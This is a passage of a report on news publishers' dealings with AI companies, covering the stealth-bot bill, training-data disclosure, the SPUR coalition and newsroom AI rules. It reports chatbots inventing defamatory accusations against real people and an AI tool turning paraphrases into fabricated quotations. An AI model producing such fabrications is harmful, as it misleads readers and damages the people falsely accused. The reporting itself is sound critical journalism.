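The bill covers only half of what Sulzberger requested, because he also wanted limits on scraping without permission. A bot that gives its real name and purpose but ignores robots.txt would not count as a stealth bot. Bots like this did much of the scraping behind his 30% figure, which TollBit could measure only because the bots had identified themselves.

Identification would still be useful, because a publisher can block a bot it recognises or charge its operator, and can use the record as evidence in court. The bill would also settle part of the argument over ChatGPT-User, because an AI agent would count as a bot even when a person started the request. The technology lawyer Evan Brown pointed out in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (2026) that the bill also covers anyone who "directs" or "causes" the use of a stealth bot.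 An AI company could therefore be responsible for a scraping service it hired, though perhaps not for buying pages a broker had already collected.

The sponsors argue that site owners can't manage visitors they can't identify. *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, from Lee's office, lists security risks, the cost of serving the extra traffic, and the difficulty of telling legitimate bots from malicious ones. It describes the bill as requiring crawlers to identify themselves, which is simpler and stricter than what the bill's text says. Some opponents describe the bill in much the same way.

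Publishers went to Washington at the end of September to lobby for the bill. Stan (2026), in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*, reported that executives from more than 300 publishers took part, including the chief executives of Condé Nast and USA Today Co. Other accounts refer to more than 300 people, who could represent far fewer companies.

Senators Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Senate version in November (Editor and Publisher, *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*). On 18 November, the News/Media Alliance announced that 131 organisations had signed a letter of support (*Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill*, 2026). Backing from both parties should help when the sponsors have to start again in January.

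### Who else the bill would catch

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) accepted that aggressive crawling can take a website offline, but objected to unmasking every bot in response.

Journalists sometimes need to disguise their crawlers. In July, writing about a similar bill in New York, EFF gave the example of The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. The Markup's crawlers presented themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that they would receive the same results as customers. If The Markup had announced its investigation, Amazon could have blocked the crawlers or changed the results. EFF also noted that Facebook had shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools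 to study misinformation there.

Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, cited a Wall Street Journal investigation that analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures by government employees. This is a weaker example than The Markup's, because collecting public records doesn't obviously require a crawler to hide its identity. Bailey and Vartanian also defended the Internet Archive, where one of them works and whose Wayback Machine has saved over a trillion web pages. An archive can easily identify its crawler, but sites can then block it, which would leave a gap in the historical record. The Internet Archive (2026) has some sympathy with publishers, because AI crawlers raise its costs too.

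Brown had similar worries about reporters, researchers, archivists, and lawyers gathering evidence, but he stressed that the bill wouldn't ban every unidentified bot. A reporter's crawler that slowly collects a few thousand pages is unlikely to burden a company like Amazon technically. The greater danger is that the bill doesn't define its phrase about a site's commercial operation, so a company might argue that an investigation into its prices burdens its business. That argument should fail, because the bill concerns how a bot accesses a site and not what a reporter later publishes, but a small newsroom might not be able to afford to fight it.

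Only public officials could bring such a case, so a company with a grudge couldn't bring one against a newsroom. But an administration hostile to a newspaper could choose to investigate its reporting methods. Publishers should worry about this more than they have, because they are asking lawmakers to give the government this power.

The second prohibition could also affect newsrooms. Rep. Bilirakis's office describes it in *Bilirakis, Lee and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* as covering bots that impersonate people "while collecting data for use in connection with generative AI services". On that reading, a reporter who collected pages with a disguised crawler and then sorted them with a chatbot might break the law, even if the crawler burdened nobody.

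Bailey and Vartanian also raised a constitutional objection. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people identify themselves before receiving certain political publications by mail. The comparison is imperfect, because those readers had to identify themselves to the government, while a bot would identify itself to the site it visits.

Opponents would prefer technical measures against aggressive crawling, but anonymity makes heavy crawling harder to control. Brown cited reporting that some scrapers use home internet addresses and pose as ordinary browsers. If a site limits each address to a few requests a minute, a crawler can get around the limit by using thousands of addresses.

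Publishers should keep supporting the bill, but ask lawmakers to define "burden" and to exempt journalism, research, security testing and archiving. Any exemption would have to forbid passing the pages to AI developers, because non-profits can also be a source of training data. The web pages in the C4 training dataset, for example, came from Common Crawl, a non-profit.

New York's bill would give news publishers more direct power by letting them obtain a subpoena to identify a crawler without having to show harm, according to Bailey and Vartanian. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. That headline was premature, because the legislature passed the bill in June but it still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Bailey and Vartanian were still describing it as a proposal in late October.

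NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, complained that a company could break the New York law without knowing it. The federal bill's first prohibition has the same weakness. The federal bill would also leave state laws in force, although the News/Media Alliance presents it as a national standard. Stan listed five other states with similar proposals, so a company could have to follow several sets of rules at once.

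### Finding out what AI companies use

Publishers need to know how AI companies use their articles before they can price a licence or decide whether to sue. The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose some of this. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content and adopt a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for older models. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

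In its template, the Commission asks developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Smaller developers can list fewer. For a dataset as broad as C4, the list would have about 1.5 million entries and probably include most sizable newspapers. But a publisher would learn only that the company had scraped its site, not which articles the company took or whether it took them from behind a paywall.

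California has required developers to post a summary of their training data since January 2026, including whether the data contains copyrighted material. Proposed US laws would require more detail. The CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would make companies notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they trained on, and the office would keep a public database.

Another Senate bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena a company's training records if they believed in good faith that the company had used their work. If the company refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. That presumption would help small publishers most, because they couldn't afford a long fight over evidence like the one the Times has had with OpenAI.

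All of these measures concern training. Sulzberger wanted to know "when and how" AI companies use news, but the European summary doesn't cover articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question. Publishers should ask for regular reports that show how often a product fetched each article, how often it used the article in an answer, and how many readers clicked through. Such reports are technically possible, since the search company Ceramic.ai already gives publishers some of this information. Totals for each article would not reveal what any individual had asked.

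Such reports would also help answer the hardest question about AI and news, which is how many readers publishers lose to chatbots. Publishers would know which stories chatbots used most and could compare that with changes in their own traffic. The reports couldn't answer the question alone, because nobody can count the visits people would have made without chatbots.

### When a chatbot defames someone

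A person can sue a newspaper that prints a damaging falsehood about them. Under American law, a private individual usually has to show that the paper was at least negligent. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the paper knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court established that rule in 1964 in a case the Times won, and investigative journalists have relied on it ever since.

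A chatbot has no knowledge or intentions in the legal sense, so courts have to look at the company's conduct. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. A judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and didn't believe the claim. The judge also found no evidence of negligence or actual malice, and Walters had lost nothing.

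Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It says Google's AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Its claim is stronger than Walters's because it can point to lost money and to people who apparently believed the falsehood. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025, so the case set no precedent.

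AI companies may have another defence under Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law covers information from "another information content provider", so a company loses the protection for any statement it helps to create. When a chatbot invents an accusation, no other provider supplied it, and the two legislators who wrote the law have said it doesn't cover generative AI. But a product that accurately quotes someone else's false statement looks more like a search engine, which courts have protected, and a summary that distorts its source falls somewhere between the two.

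Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to remove Section 230 protection from generative AI, but their bill never passed. Publishers could reasonably ask Congress for a narrower version that makes a company liable under ordinary defamation law for sentences its product writes.

Publishers should not ask for automatic liability for AI errors. Newsrooms also use AI, and a publisher whose chatbot summarised an article wrongly would be liable under the same law. Publishers also should not support any change that weakens the actual malice rule, because politicians who want to sue newspapers would benefit most.

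Requiring warnings would not solve the problem either. On 20 November 2026 Governor Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have made AI companies warn users that their products could be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Two state legislators had introduced it after Meta's AI falsely accused them and several colleagues of sexual harassment. Hochul said it was too broad and might violate free speech protections. The bill might have helped AI companies in court, because OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour against Walters. Sulzberger complained about this kind of disclaimer, quoting Microsoft's old warning that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only".

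### AI companies' money

New York's legislature had passed the warnings bill almost unanimously. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, Campbell reported, and their constitutional objections resembled those in Hochul's statement. That doesn't prove lobbying caused the veto, but publishers may need more than broad support in a legislature.

Sulzberger said the venture capital firm behind many AI investments was now the largest political donor in the United States. He didn't name the firm, but he almost certainly meant Andreessen Horowitz. The firm helped found Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It has also given heavily to a group that supports the cryptocurrency industry.

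The claim is plausible for the campaign before the 2026 midterm elections, but Sulzberger gave no amount or period. It would be hard to defend over several years, because Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections. The answer may also depend on whether the firm's founders count as part of it, and some political groups don't disclose their donors. Publishers who repeat the claim should check it against federal election records and give the dates.

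The money also has less to do with journalism than Sulzberger implied. Leading the Future has campaigned mainly against state regulation of AI, not over copyright or scraping. AI companies don't all want the same laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safety rules. Lobbying budgets also vary, with Meta reporting more than $24 million in federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million.

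Publishers can't match those sums, but members of Congress care about newspapers in their own districts. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* asks Alliance members to contact their representatives and offers a sample editorial supporting the bill. A local editor can probably get a meeting more easily than a larger donor's lobbyist can.

The sample editorial is riskier. If a newspaper prints a trade group's words as its own opinion on a bill that would benefit the paper financially, readers have good reason to feel misled. A publisher that wants to campaign should write its own editorial, state its financial interest, and let its reporters cover the bill's opponents as they would in any other dispute.

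## What can publishers achieve by acting together?

Publishers can work together to agree on technical rules, share legal costs and, in some countries, negotiate as a group. They haven't yet shown that acting together makes AI companies pay more. The largest new coalition, SPUR, has published a standard for reporting how AI products use news, but publishers will get little data from it unless AI companies agree to send the reports.

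Sulzberger told the congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented". In a passage that The Nation quoted, he said working together was the industry's "only path" to counteracting the technology companies.

### Why publishers bargain badly alone

An AI company can do without any single publisher, because others report most of the same events, but it would struggle if most publishers withheld their work.

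Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot company needs at least four of a country's ten publishers to offer a useful news product. With four, it would earn $70 million a year, and each extra publisher would add $5 million, so all ten would bring in $100 million. If nine have already signed, the tenth is worth only $5 million to the company. But if all ten refuse together, the company has no product, so the group can bargain over the whole $100 million.

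The hard part is keeping the group together. Suppose the ten publishers hold out for $9 million each. The company can offer $10 million to each of the first four that sign, and then it has no reason to pay the other six more than $5 million each. It spends at most $70 million instead of $90 million. Each of the first four gets $1 million more than it would have with the group, while each of the other six gets at least $4 million less, so every publisher has a reason to sign early.

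Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. This could easily split publishers, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI is trying to do so.

The example also assumes that publishers can withhold their articles. But some bots ignore publishers' instructions and scraping services sell copies, so a joint refusal would be weak unless publishers could also block the bots or win in court. Cooperation makes it cheaper for publishers to use their rights, but courts still decide what those rights are.

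### SPUR

SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) began partly as a response to rising costs. In June 2025 Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, suggested a "kind of NATO for news". He said publishers were each spending more every year just "trying to hold stuff back", according to Press Gazette's *UK news giants form NATO for news group to defend against AI* (2026).

The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News launched the coalition in February 2026. Mediahuis, a Belgian company with newspapers in several European countries, later joined as a founding member. On 3 June, the last day of the Marseille congress, SPUR announced 30 new members, including CMA Media, the congress's co-host. Tobitt (2026) explained in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* that founding members pay higher fees and sit on the board, small publishers can join as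 associates for a nominal fee, and trade bodies such as WAN-IFRA are affiliates. The Associated Press became the first American founding member in July.

The New York Times joined the coalition on 12 October, more than four months after the speech, as one of over 40 new members that included The Economist, The Atlantic and Agence France-Presse. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) put the total at more than 80 members in over 20 countries. Sweeting (2026), in *Controlling the Machines*, counted 76. Both totals include trade associations, which represent many more publishers than the membership list shows.

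In November the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, took a seat on the coalition's board. *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026) did not list the Times among the other board members at the time, so Sulzberger's company has joined the coalition but doesn't appear to be helping to run it.

The SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions* describes it as a non-profit that develops standards and best practice, and promises members "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". SPUR does not license anyone's work. Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, told the Marseille congress that collective licensing would "minimise the outcome". He may be right about the Guardian, which already has a deal with OpenAI and could lose by accepting a common price, but collective licensing is unlikely to leave a regional paper with no offer worse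 off.

SPUR leaves the bargaining problem largely unsolved because members can sign their own deals, so an AI company can still buy off the publishers it needs most. It is still the closest thing so far to the common plan that Branko Brkic wanted from Sulzberger, and it offers some practical help. By the summer, SPUR had tested members' sites against scraping tools and was preparing a report on which defences worked, according to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*.

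Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of Le Monde, doubted that joining was worthwhile. He asked in Marseille why a company that has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta should pay to be "on the passenger seat", and argued that collective action could make a publisher less agile. David Buttle, SPUR's co-founder, answered in an interview with the journalist Ulrike Langer that such deals give "the illusion of control", because OpenAI would use Le Monde's articles whether or not they had a deal.

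Dreyfus has the better argument if only Le Monde's interests are considered. SPUR's standard is open-source, so his company can use it without joining, and would probably benefit from anything the coalition wins. But if every publisher with a deal stayed out for that reason, SPUR would have very little influence.

Publishers have tried alliances before. Alessandro De Zanche, a former News UK executive, recalled in Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* that their joint networks for selling online advertising ended up as a few sales channels among dozens. He thought SPUR was different because it was about permission rather than price. That is a real difference, but permission only matters if AI companies need it.

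### From the article to the usage record

SPUR released version 1.0 of its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October 2026, as Granger (2026), in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*, reported. Telemetry here means automatic reports that an AI system sends about its own activity. If someone asks a chatbot how parliament voted, and the chatbot draws on a regional paper's article, the process should go roughly like this:

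1. The paper has already posted a small file on its website with the address where it wants to receive reports.
2. The chatbot retrieves the article, either from the site or from a copy stored earlier. It records a "retrieved" event and gives it an identifier, so that later records can refer back to it.
3. The system loads the article into the material the model uses to write its answer. This event is called "grounded".
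4. If the answer refers to the article, the system records it as "cited".
5. If the user sees the article or an excerpt from it, the system records it as "presented".
6. If the user clicks the link or otherwise responds to the article, the system records it as "engaged".
7. The AI company sends these records to the paper's address. Each one identifies the article and says what happened and when.

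The SPUR Coalition adds stricter terms for companies that want it to recognise them as compliant. The June draft of its *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* required them to report every event separately and in real time, to a destination the publisher chose. It allowed the records to pass through an intermediary that showed each publisher only its own events.

Publishers would learn most from comparing the stages. If a chatbot used a paper's articles in 50,000 answers and sent back 100 clicks, the paper would have much better evidence than its server logs that the chatbot was replacing visits. Buttle wants publishers to charge for these uses, much as they charge advertisers each time someone sees an ad. The standard doesn't set a price, and publishers would learn little from it about training, since the five events track how an article ends up in an answer.

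### What AI companies would have to accept

AI companies would first have to agree to send the records. The standard is voluntary, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, found no sign that any AI company had committed to it. SPUR had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join a board that would discuss licensing and reporting rules, but none had confirmed by early October. TollBit and two other intermediaries say they will build the standard into their products, but they can't see what happens inside a chatbot.

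The companies would also have to report honestly and completely because, as with pay-per-use, publishers can't see how a chatbot uses an article after retrieving it. Langer pointed out that even a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a record, not that the record was true or that the company had reported every use. Buttle proposes writing audit rights into contracts and having independent firms do the checking, as the advertising industry did when it had a serious fraud problem. SPUR's technical committee scheduled its first discussion of auditing for 15 October, almost two weeks after the standard came out.

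A publisher can require usage reports as a condition of a licence. But a company that doesn't want a licence can ignore the condition, and Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, acknowledged that buying articles from a scraping service is often quicker than negotiating for them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also begun to offer usage reports. If those become the norm, publishers will get some data, but in the form each company prefers. According to Tobitt, Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, who runs strategic partnerships at the Times, said the paper had joined SPUR to work on standards that are "not unilaterally set by tech platforms".

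Sweeting compared SPUR's aim to the Hollywood studios' control of DVDs. The studios licensed the encryption that protected their discs, so electronics companies had to accept the studios' terms to make a player that could show a Hollywood film. Publishers lack that control because an AI system can read an article without using SPUR's standard. Sweeting thought fear of lawsuits or a government mandate might persuade AI companies to use it.

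Publishers are already trying to get governments involved. Seven publisher groups backed the standard before the EU-Canada summit in late October (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). Buttle expects more from the courts. He told Langer that a US ruling against unlicensed retrieval is "likely to force a licensing market into existence". That is probably the best argument for SPUR's work now, because publishers will need a way to count uses if such a ruling comes.

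### Other ways to organise

Publishers have tried several other forms of cooperation, and some go further than SPUR.

| Scheme | What it does | How the price is set | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPUR | Writes shared standards | Each publisher negotiates | First standard released in October |
| RSL standard | Lets a website state its terms to bots | Each publisher decides | In use, but bots can ignore it |
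| RSL Collective | Offers one licence for all members' work | One price for the whole group | Plan under review in the spring |
| ProRata | Answers questions from licensed articles | Half of revenue, split by contribution | On more than 150 titles |
| Danish alliance | Negotiates for nearly all Danish news | The group negotiates | Suing OpenAI and LinkedIn |

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is a standard for machine-readable licence terms. Unlike robots.txt, an RSL file can set conditions, such as payment, for a bot's use of an article. It doesn't stop a bot that ignores the conditions, but it makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the publisher consented. An RSL licence can also require reports that follow SPUR's standard.

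The RSL Collective, a separate body launched in September 2025, would sell AI companies a single licence for all its members' work. When the Reuters Institute described it in the first half of 2026, it had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, People Inc. and Reddit, but its licensing plan wasn't yet active. This could solve a problem for AI companies, which can't sign separate contracts with hundreds of thousands of publishers. It could also help small publishers that would never get an offer of their own. But members can opt out of particular licences, so an AI company could still sign the largest members separately and pay less for the rest.

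ProRata builds a search box that publishers put on their own sites. A reader might ask a question about an article and get an answer drawn partly from that publisher and partly from others, with an advertisement beside it. If the advertisement earned $10 and two publishers supplied 70% and 30% of the answer, they would get $3.50 and $1.50, and ProRata would keep $5. A publisher can also earn money by hosting the box or selling the advertisement.

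Danish publishers have gone furthest in acting together. In 2021 they set up a collective management organisation, DPCMO, which represents almost the entire national news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over search snippets, although it still disagrees with Google about the value of its members' work. When the Reuters Institute reported on DPCMO, it had no deals with most of the major AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said OpenAI and Google did not dispute training their AI models, including Gemini, on Danish articles but would not pay.

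Mediation failed because the companies could decline to take part. In February 2026, DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn. It accuses OpenAI of training on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024, and of giving publishers no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023.

Denmark is the best available test of whether unity is enough, and so far it hasn't been. No Danish publisher has signed a separate deal with OpenAI, but Denmark has only about six million people, and an AI company can do without Danish news much more easily than without most English-language news. The publishers may still win in court. A win would owe as much to copyright law as to their unity, though the alliance would have made the case affordable.

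### What competition law allows

Competitors generally can't legally agree on prices or on a joint refusal to sell. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had together stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. Ten American newspapers would run much the same risk if they agreed to block OpenAI until it paid each of them $9 million. Each newspaper may decide on its own to block a bot, but agreeing with the others to do it creates the legal danger. Digiday describes SPUR's logic as dozens of publishers "moving in lockstep on blocks", which could therefore be legally risky in the US.

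SPUR reduces this risk by writing technical standards and leaving prices to its members. A collective that sells one licence needs a different defence, such as that of the American songwriters' societies ASCAP and BMI, which have long sold blanket licences covering millions of songs. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat these licences as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because songwriters could still license their work separately. The societies operate under settlements with the Justice Department that date back to 1941, and a court can set their rates. A news collective could make the same argument, but it should expect similar supervision.

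Congress has considered an antitrust exemption for news publishers. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let them bargain as a group with the largest technology platforms. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but neither house passed it. The bill left out newspapers with 1,500 or more full-time employees, so the Times would not have qualified. In March 2026 the White House suggested that Congress consider collective licensing, which could revive the idea.

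Other countries already have exemptions. Australia's competition regulator allowed an association of regional newspapers to bargain with Google and Facebook in 2021. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 also permits collective bargaining. In response, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year into a fund for news organisations, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. EU law recognises collective management organisations like Denmark's, but they must still follow competition rules.

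### The Napster comparison

According to The Media Leader, Sulzberger told the congress to "study how our colleagues in music managed their Napster moment." The record companies sued Napster together in December 1999. It shut down in 2001 after losing in court, but other file-sharing services replaced it. The industry then took legal action against some 35,000 Americans, which made the industry very unpopular and didn't stop the copying.

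US revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s, and didn't pass its 1999 level until 2021, before adjusting for inflation. Most of the recovery came from licensed services. Doug Leeds, RSL's co-founder, told the Reuters Institute that people wanted to get one song without buying an album, that Napster let them do it, and that Apple and Spotify later sold them the same convenience. On that reading, publishers should sue but also help build products that people prefer to the unlicensed ones, and they should expect this to take longer than many of them can afford.

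The record companies' response to AI is a closer parallel. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written descriptions. Although the record companies sued together, they settled separately. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made, which gave Universal control as well as money. Warner settled with both firms the following month, while Universal and Sony were still suing Suno.

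Those three companies control most of the world's recorded music, and that is where the comparison with news is weakest. A streaming service without Universal's artists would lose customers quickly, but few people would notice if a chatbot stopped using one newspaper. Copyright also fully protects the particular recording a listener wants, but it doesn't protect facts, which are mostly what people want when they ask about a parliamentary vote. Old songs keep earning for decades, so a record company can wait out a long lawsuit, while most news articles lose their value within days.

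The opponents are also different. Napster was a start-up with almost no income, and one court defeat was enough to close it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google can pay for years of litigation and survive a very large damages award. News publishers have one advantage over music companies, because AI products need new reporting every day, whereas a music generator can learn a great deal from an old catalogue.

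### Joint briefs and creative allies

American competition law largely allows publishers to go to court together, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government, including the courts. Fourteen publishers jointly sued Cohere in February 2025. Publishers that can't afford to sue can still sign an amicus brief, which costs little when many organisations share one lawyer.

A brief can't add evidence to a case, and a judge can ignore it. It is most useful when it covers something the parties haven't. In the Times's case, regional papers that could explain how a ruling would affect publishers whose subscriptions aren't growing would probably be the most valuable signatories. Another brief from a national newspaper repeating the Times's arguments would add very little. The best opportunity may come on appeal, because whichever side loses before Judge Stein will almost certainly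 challenge the decision, and the appeals court's ruling will bind other judges.

Other creative industries can help too. GEMA, a German music rights society, brought the case that led to the Munich court's ruling on song lyrics, which publishers elsewhere in Europe can now cite. In February 2025, British newspapers ran a shared front-page campaign against a government plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. On the same day, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. The government later stopped describing the plan as its preferred option, although many other groups had opposed it.

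These allies don't want exactly what publishers want. Musicians and novelists mostly object to training, while a newspaper may lose more from retrieval, so an AI company could satisfy the musicians and novelists without giving newspapers anything. Freelance writers and photographers also own the rights to some of what newspapers publish. A publisher that wants their support in court should be ready to share its licensing income with them.

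## How should newsrooms use AI themselves?

Newsrooms should use AI most freely to search and sort material that a journalist will check, and most cautiously for anything readers will see. The Times has mostly worked this way, although in 2026 it began testing AI summaries that no editor reads before they are published. Sulzberger wanted publishers to adopt AI aggressively once they had standards for it, and warned that reluctance to use it was "a recipe for failure".

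Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the biggest US news union, disagrees. He told Fast Company that newsrooms shouldn't "lean into the very unpopular thing" and should concentrate on people telling stories (quoted in Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). Sulzberger also thinks AI is unpopular, but he sees that as an opportunity to persuade lawmakers. Readers may well dislike news written by AI without minding that a reporter used it to search three million pages.

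### The Times's rules

The Times adopted three principles for generative AI in March 2024, according to InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*. AI should serve the paper's journalism, people should guide and review its use, and the paper should tell readers when that use is substantial. Under the second principle, any newsroom use must begin with "factual information vetted by our journalists", and editors must review the result.

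In February 2025 the paper gave staff more detailed rules, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). They could use AI to suggest headlines, summarise Times articles or think up interview questions. They could not use it to:

- draft or significantly revise an article
- process other people's copyrighted material, particularly confidential material from sources
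- get around a paywall
- make images or video for publication, except to demonstrate the technology, with a label

Confidential material needs special care because a reporter who pastes a leaked document into a chatbot may be giving it to another company. The Times warned that it could lose the legal right to protect its sources and notes by misusing unapproved tools.

Read literally, the principle about vetted information would rule out some of the paper's best uses of AI, which start with files that no journalist has read. It is a good rule for text meant for readers, but in research, journalists have to do the checking after they use AI.

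### Searching more than anyone could read

The Times's main research tool, Cheatsheet, looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter uploads documents or transcripts and runs "recipes", which are tested AI routines for jobs such as translating text or extracting quotations. Nguyen (2025) explained in *Inside The New York Times’s A.I. toolkit* that Cheatsheet labels AI-generated columns so reporters know to verify them.

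New York Times reporters investigating Donald Trump's age and mental fitness used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of his speeches for traits such as rambling and profanity. They then vetted a much smaller set of examples for the article, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. The Times told the awards that its journalists treat AI output as leads and check every quotation or finding against the original evidence before publishing.

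When the Justice Department released about three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein, the Times built a tool that answered reporters' questions with citations to the files. Kirsten Danis, a senior investigations editor, told the Reuters Institute that AI helped find patterns but that editors and reporters did most of the work.

These tools often rely on semantic search, which finds passages with a similar meaning even if they use different words. Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy* gives the example of an election interference group whose members never said outright that they planned to spread misinformation, so a keyword search would have missed what they meant.

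Checking what AI found doesn't show what it missed. Suppose a tool flags 200 pages out of 10,000 and a reporter reads them all. She could also read a random sample of 300 unflagged pages. If none were relevant, she could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the unflagged pages were, which could still be nearly 100 pages. That is good enough for choosing which leads to follow, but not for writing that the files never mention someone.

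Statistics produced by AI need a similar check. The Times collected 525,000 images for a story about Grok, the chatbot on X, and ran two image recognition models on them. It reported that at least 41% of posts likely contained sexualised images of women. Journalists couldn't check that many images by hand, but they can label a random sample and see how often the models are wrong.

### When AI errors reach readers

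In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing invented quotations attributed to a software developer, Scott Shambaugh. The reporter said he had tried to use AI to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog, got paraphrases instead, and hadn't checked them against the original. Ars Technica already banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and published to demonstrate the technology. But the reporter thought he was quoting a person, so he had no reason to think the ban applied.

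A ban on AI writing articles wouldn't have prevented this error either, but the Associated Press's rule would have. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett told AP staff to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material. Under that rule, the Ars Technica reporter would have had to check each quotation against the blog, which would have taken a few minutes. The Times's practice of checking every quotation would also have caught the error, and the Times needs it because Cheatsheet extracts quotations too.

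The Times had its own failure that spring. Bolies (2026) reported that a freelance critic had used AI for a Times book review, and Poynter (2026) reported that the review's language was similar to another review's. Ordinary editing is a weak defence against this, because an editor has little reason to suspect a fluent review by a known critic. Publishers should put their AI rules in freelancers' contracts and ask about AI use when freelancers submit articles.

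Politico published unedited, AI-written "Live Summaries" of events including the 2024 Democratic convention. NewsGuild called them "error-riddled" in *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening*. An editor could have caught many of the mistakes, but editing would have delayed the summaries, and speed was presumably much of their appeal. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the feature violated the union's contract, and Politico has agreed not to revive it.

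### The contract dispute at the Times

The Times Guild represents nearly 1,500 staff, whose contract was due to expire on 26 February 2026, according to CWA, its parent union. The Guild wants a share of the money from AI licensing, human oversight of all AI use, and disclosure to readers. It also wants journalists to be able to remove their names from work in which the paper used AI without their knowledge, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

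Management agreed not to make digital replicas of employees without their consent, but in April it rejected or changed most of the other proposals. Marc Lacey, a managing editor, said in NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* that the paper favoured safeguards but thought it "imprudent" to write restrictions into a contract while the technology was changing so fast.

The Guild has asked for 22.5% of income from training licences. If that share applied to all of the $20 million to $25 million Amazon reportedly pays each year, each member would get roughly $3,000 to $3,750. Isaac Aronow, who is on the bargaining committee, pointed out that staff already receive a percentage when the Times licenses an individual article abroad. Lacey replied that the paper's journalists are among the best paid in the industry and that licensing income helps fund the newsroom.

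The Guild wants fair payment from the Times and some control over how it uses journalists' work, which is much of what Sulzberger wants from AI companies. The comparison is imperfect because the Times pays its journalists to produce the work and generally owns it. But when a publisher makes this argument in public, its staff will probably make it too.

In July, New York Times management told the Guild it would test AI summaries in the paper's search results. *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reported that a small group of visitors was seeing summaries of Times articles that no journalist had reviewed. The Guild said this broke the paper's standards. Its chair, Jim Luttrell, called the AI policies "meaningless" because management could change or violate them at will.

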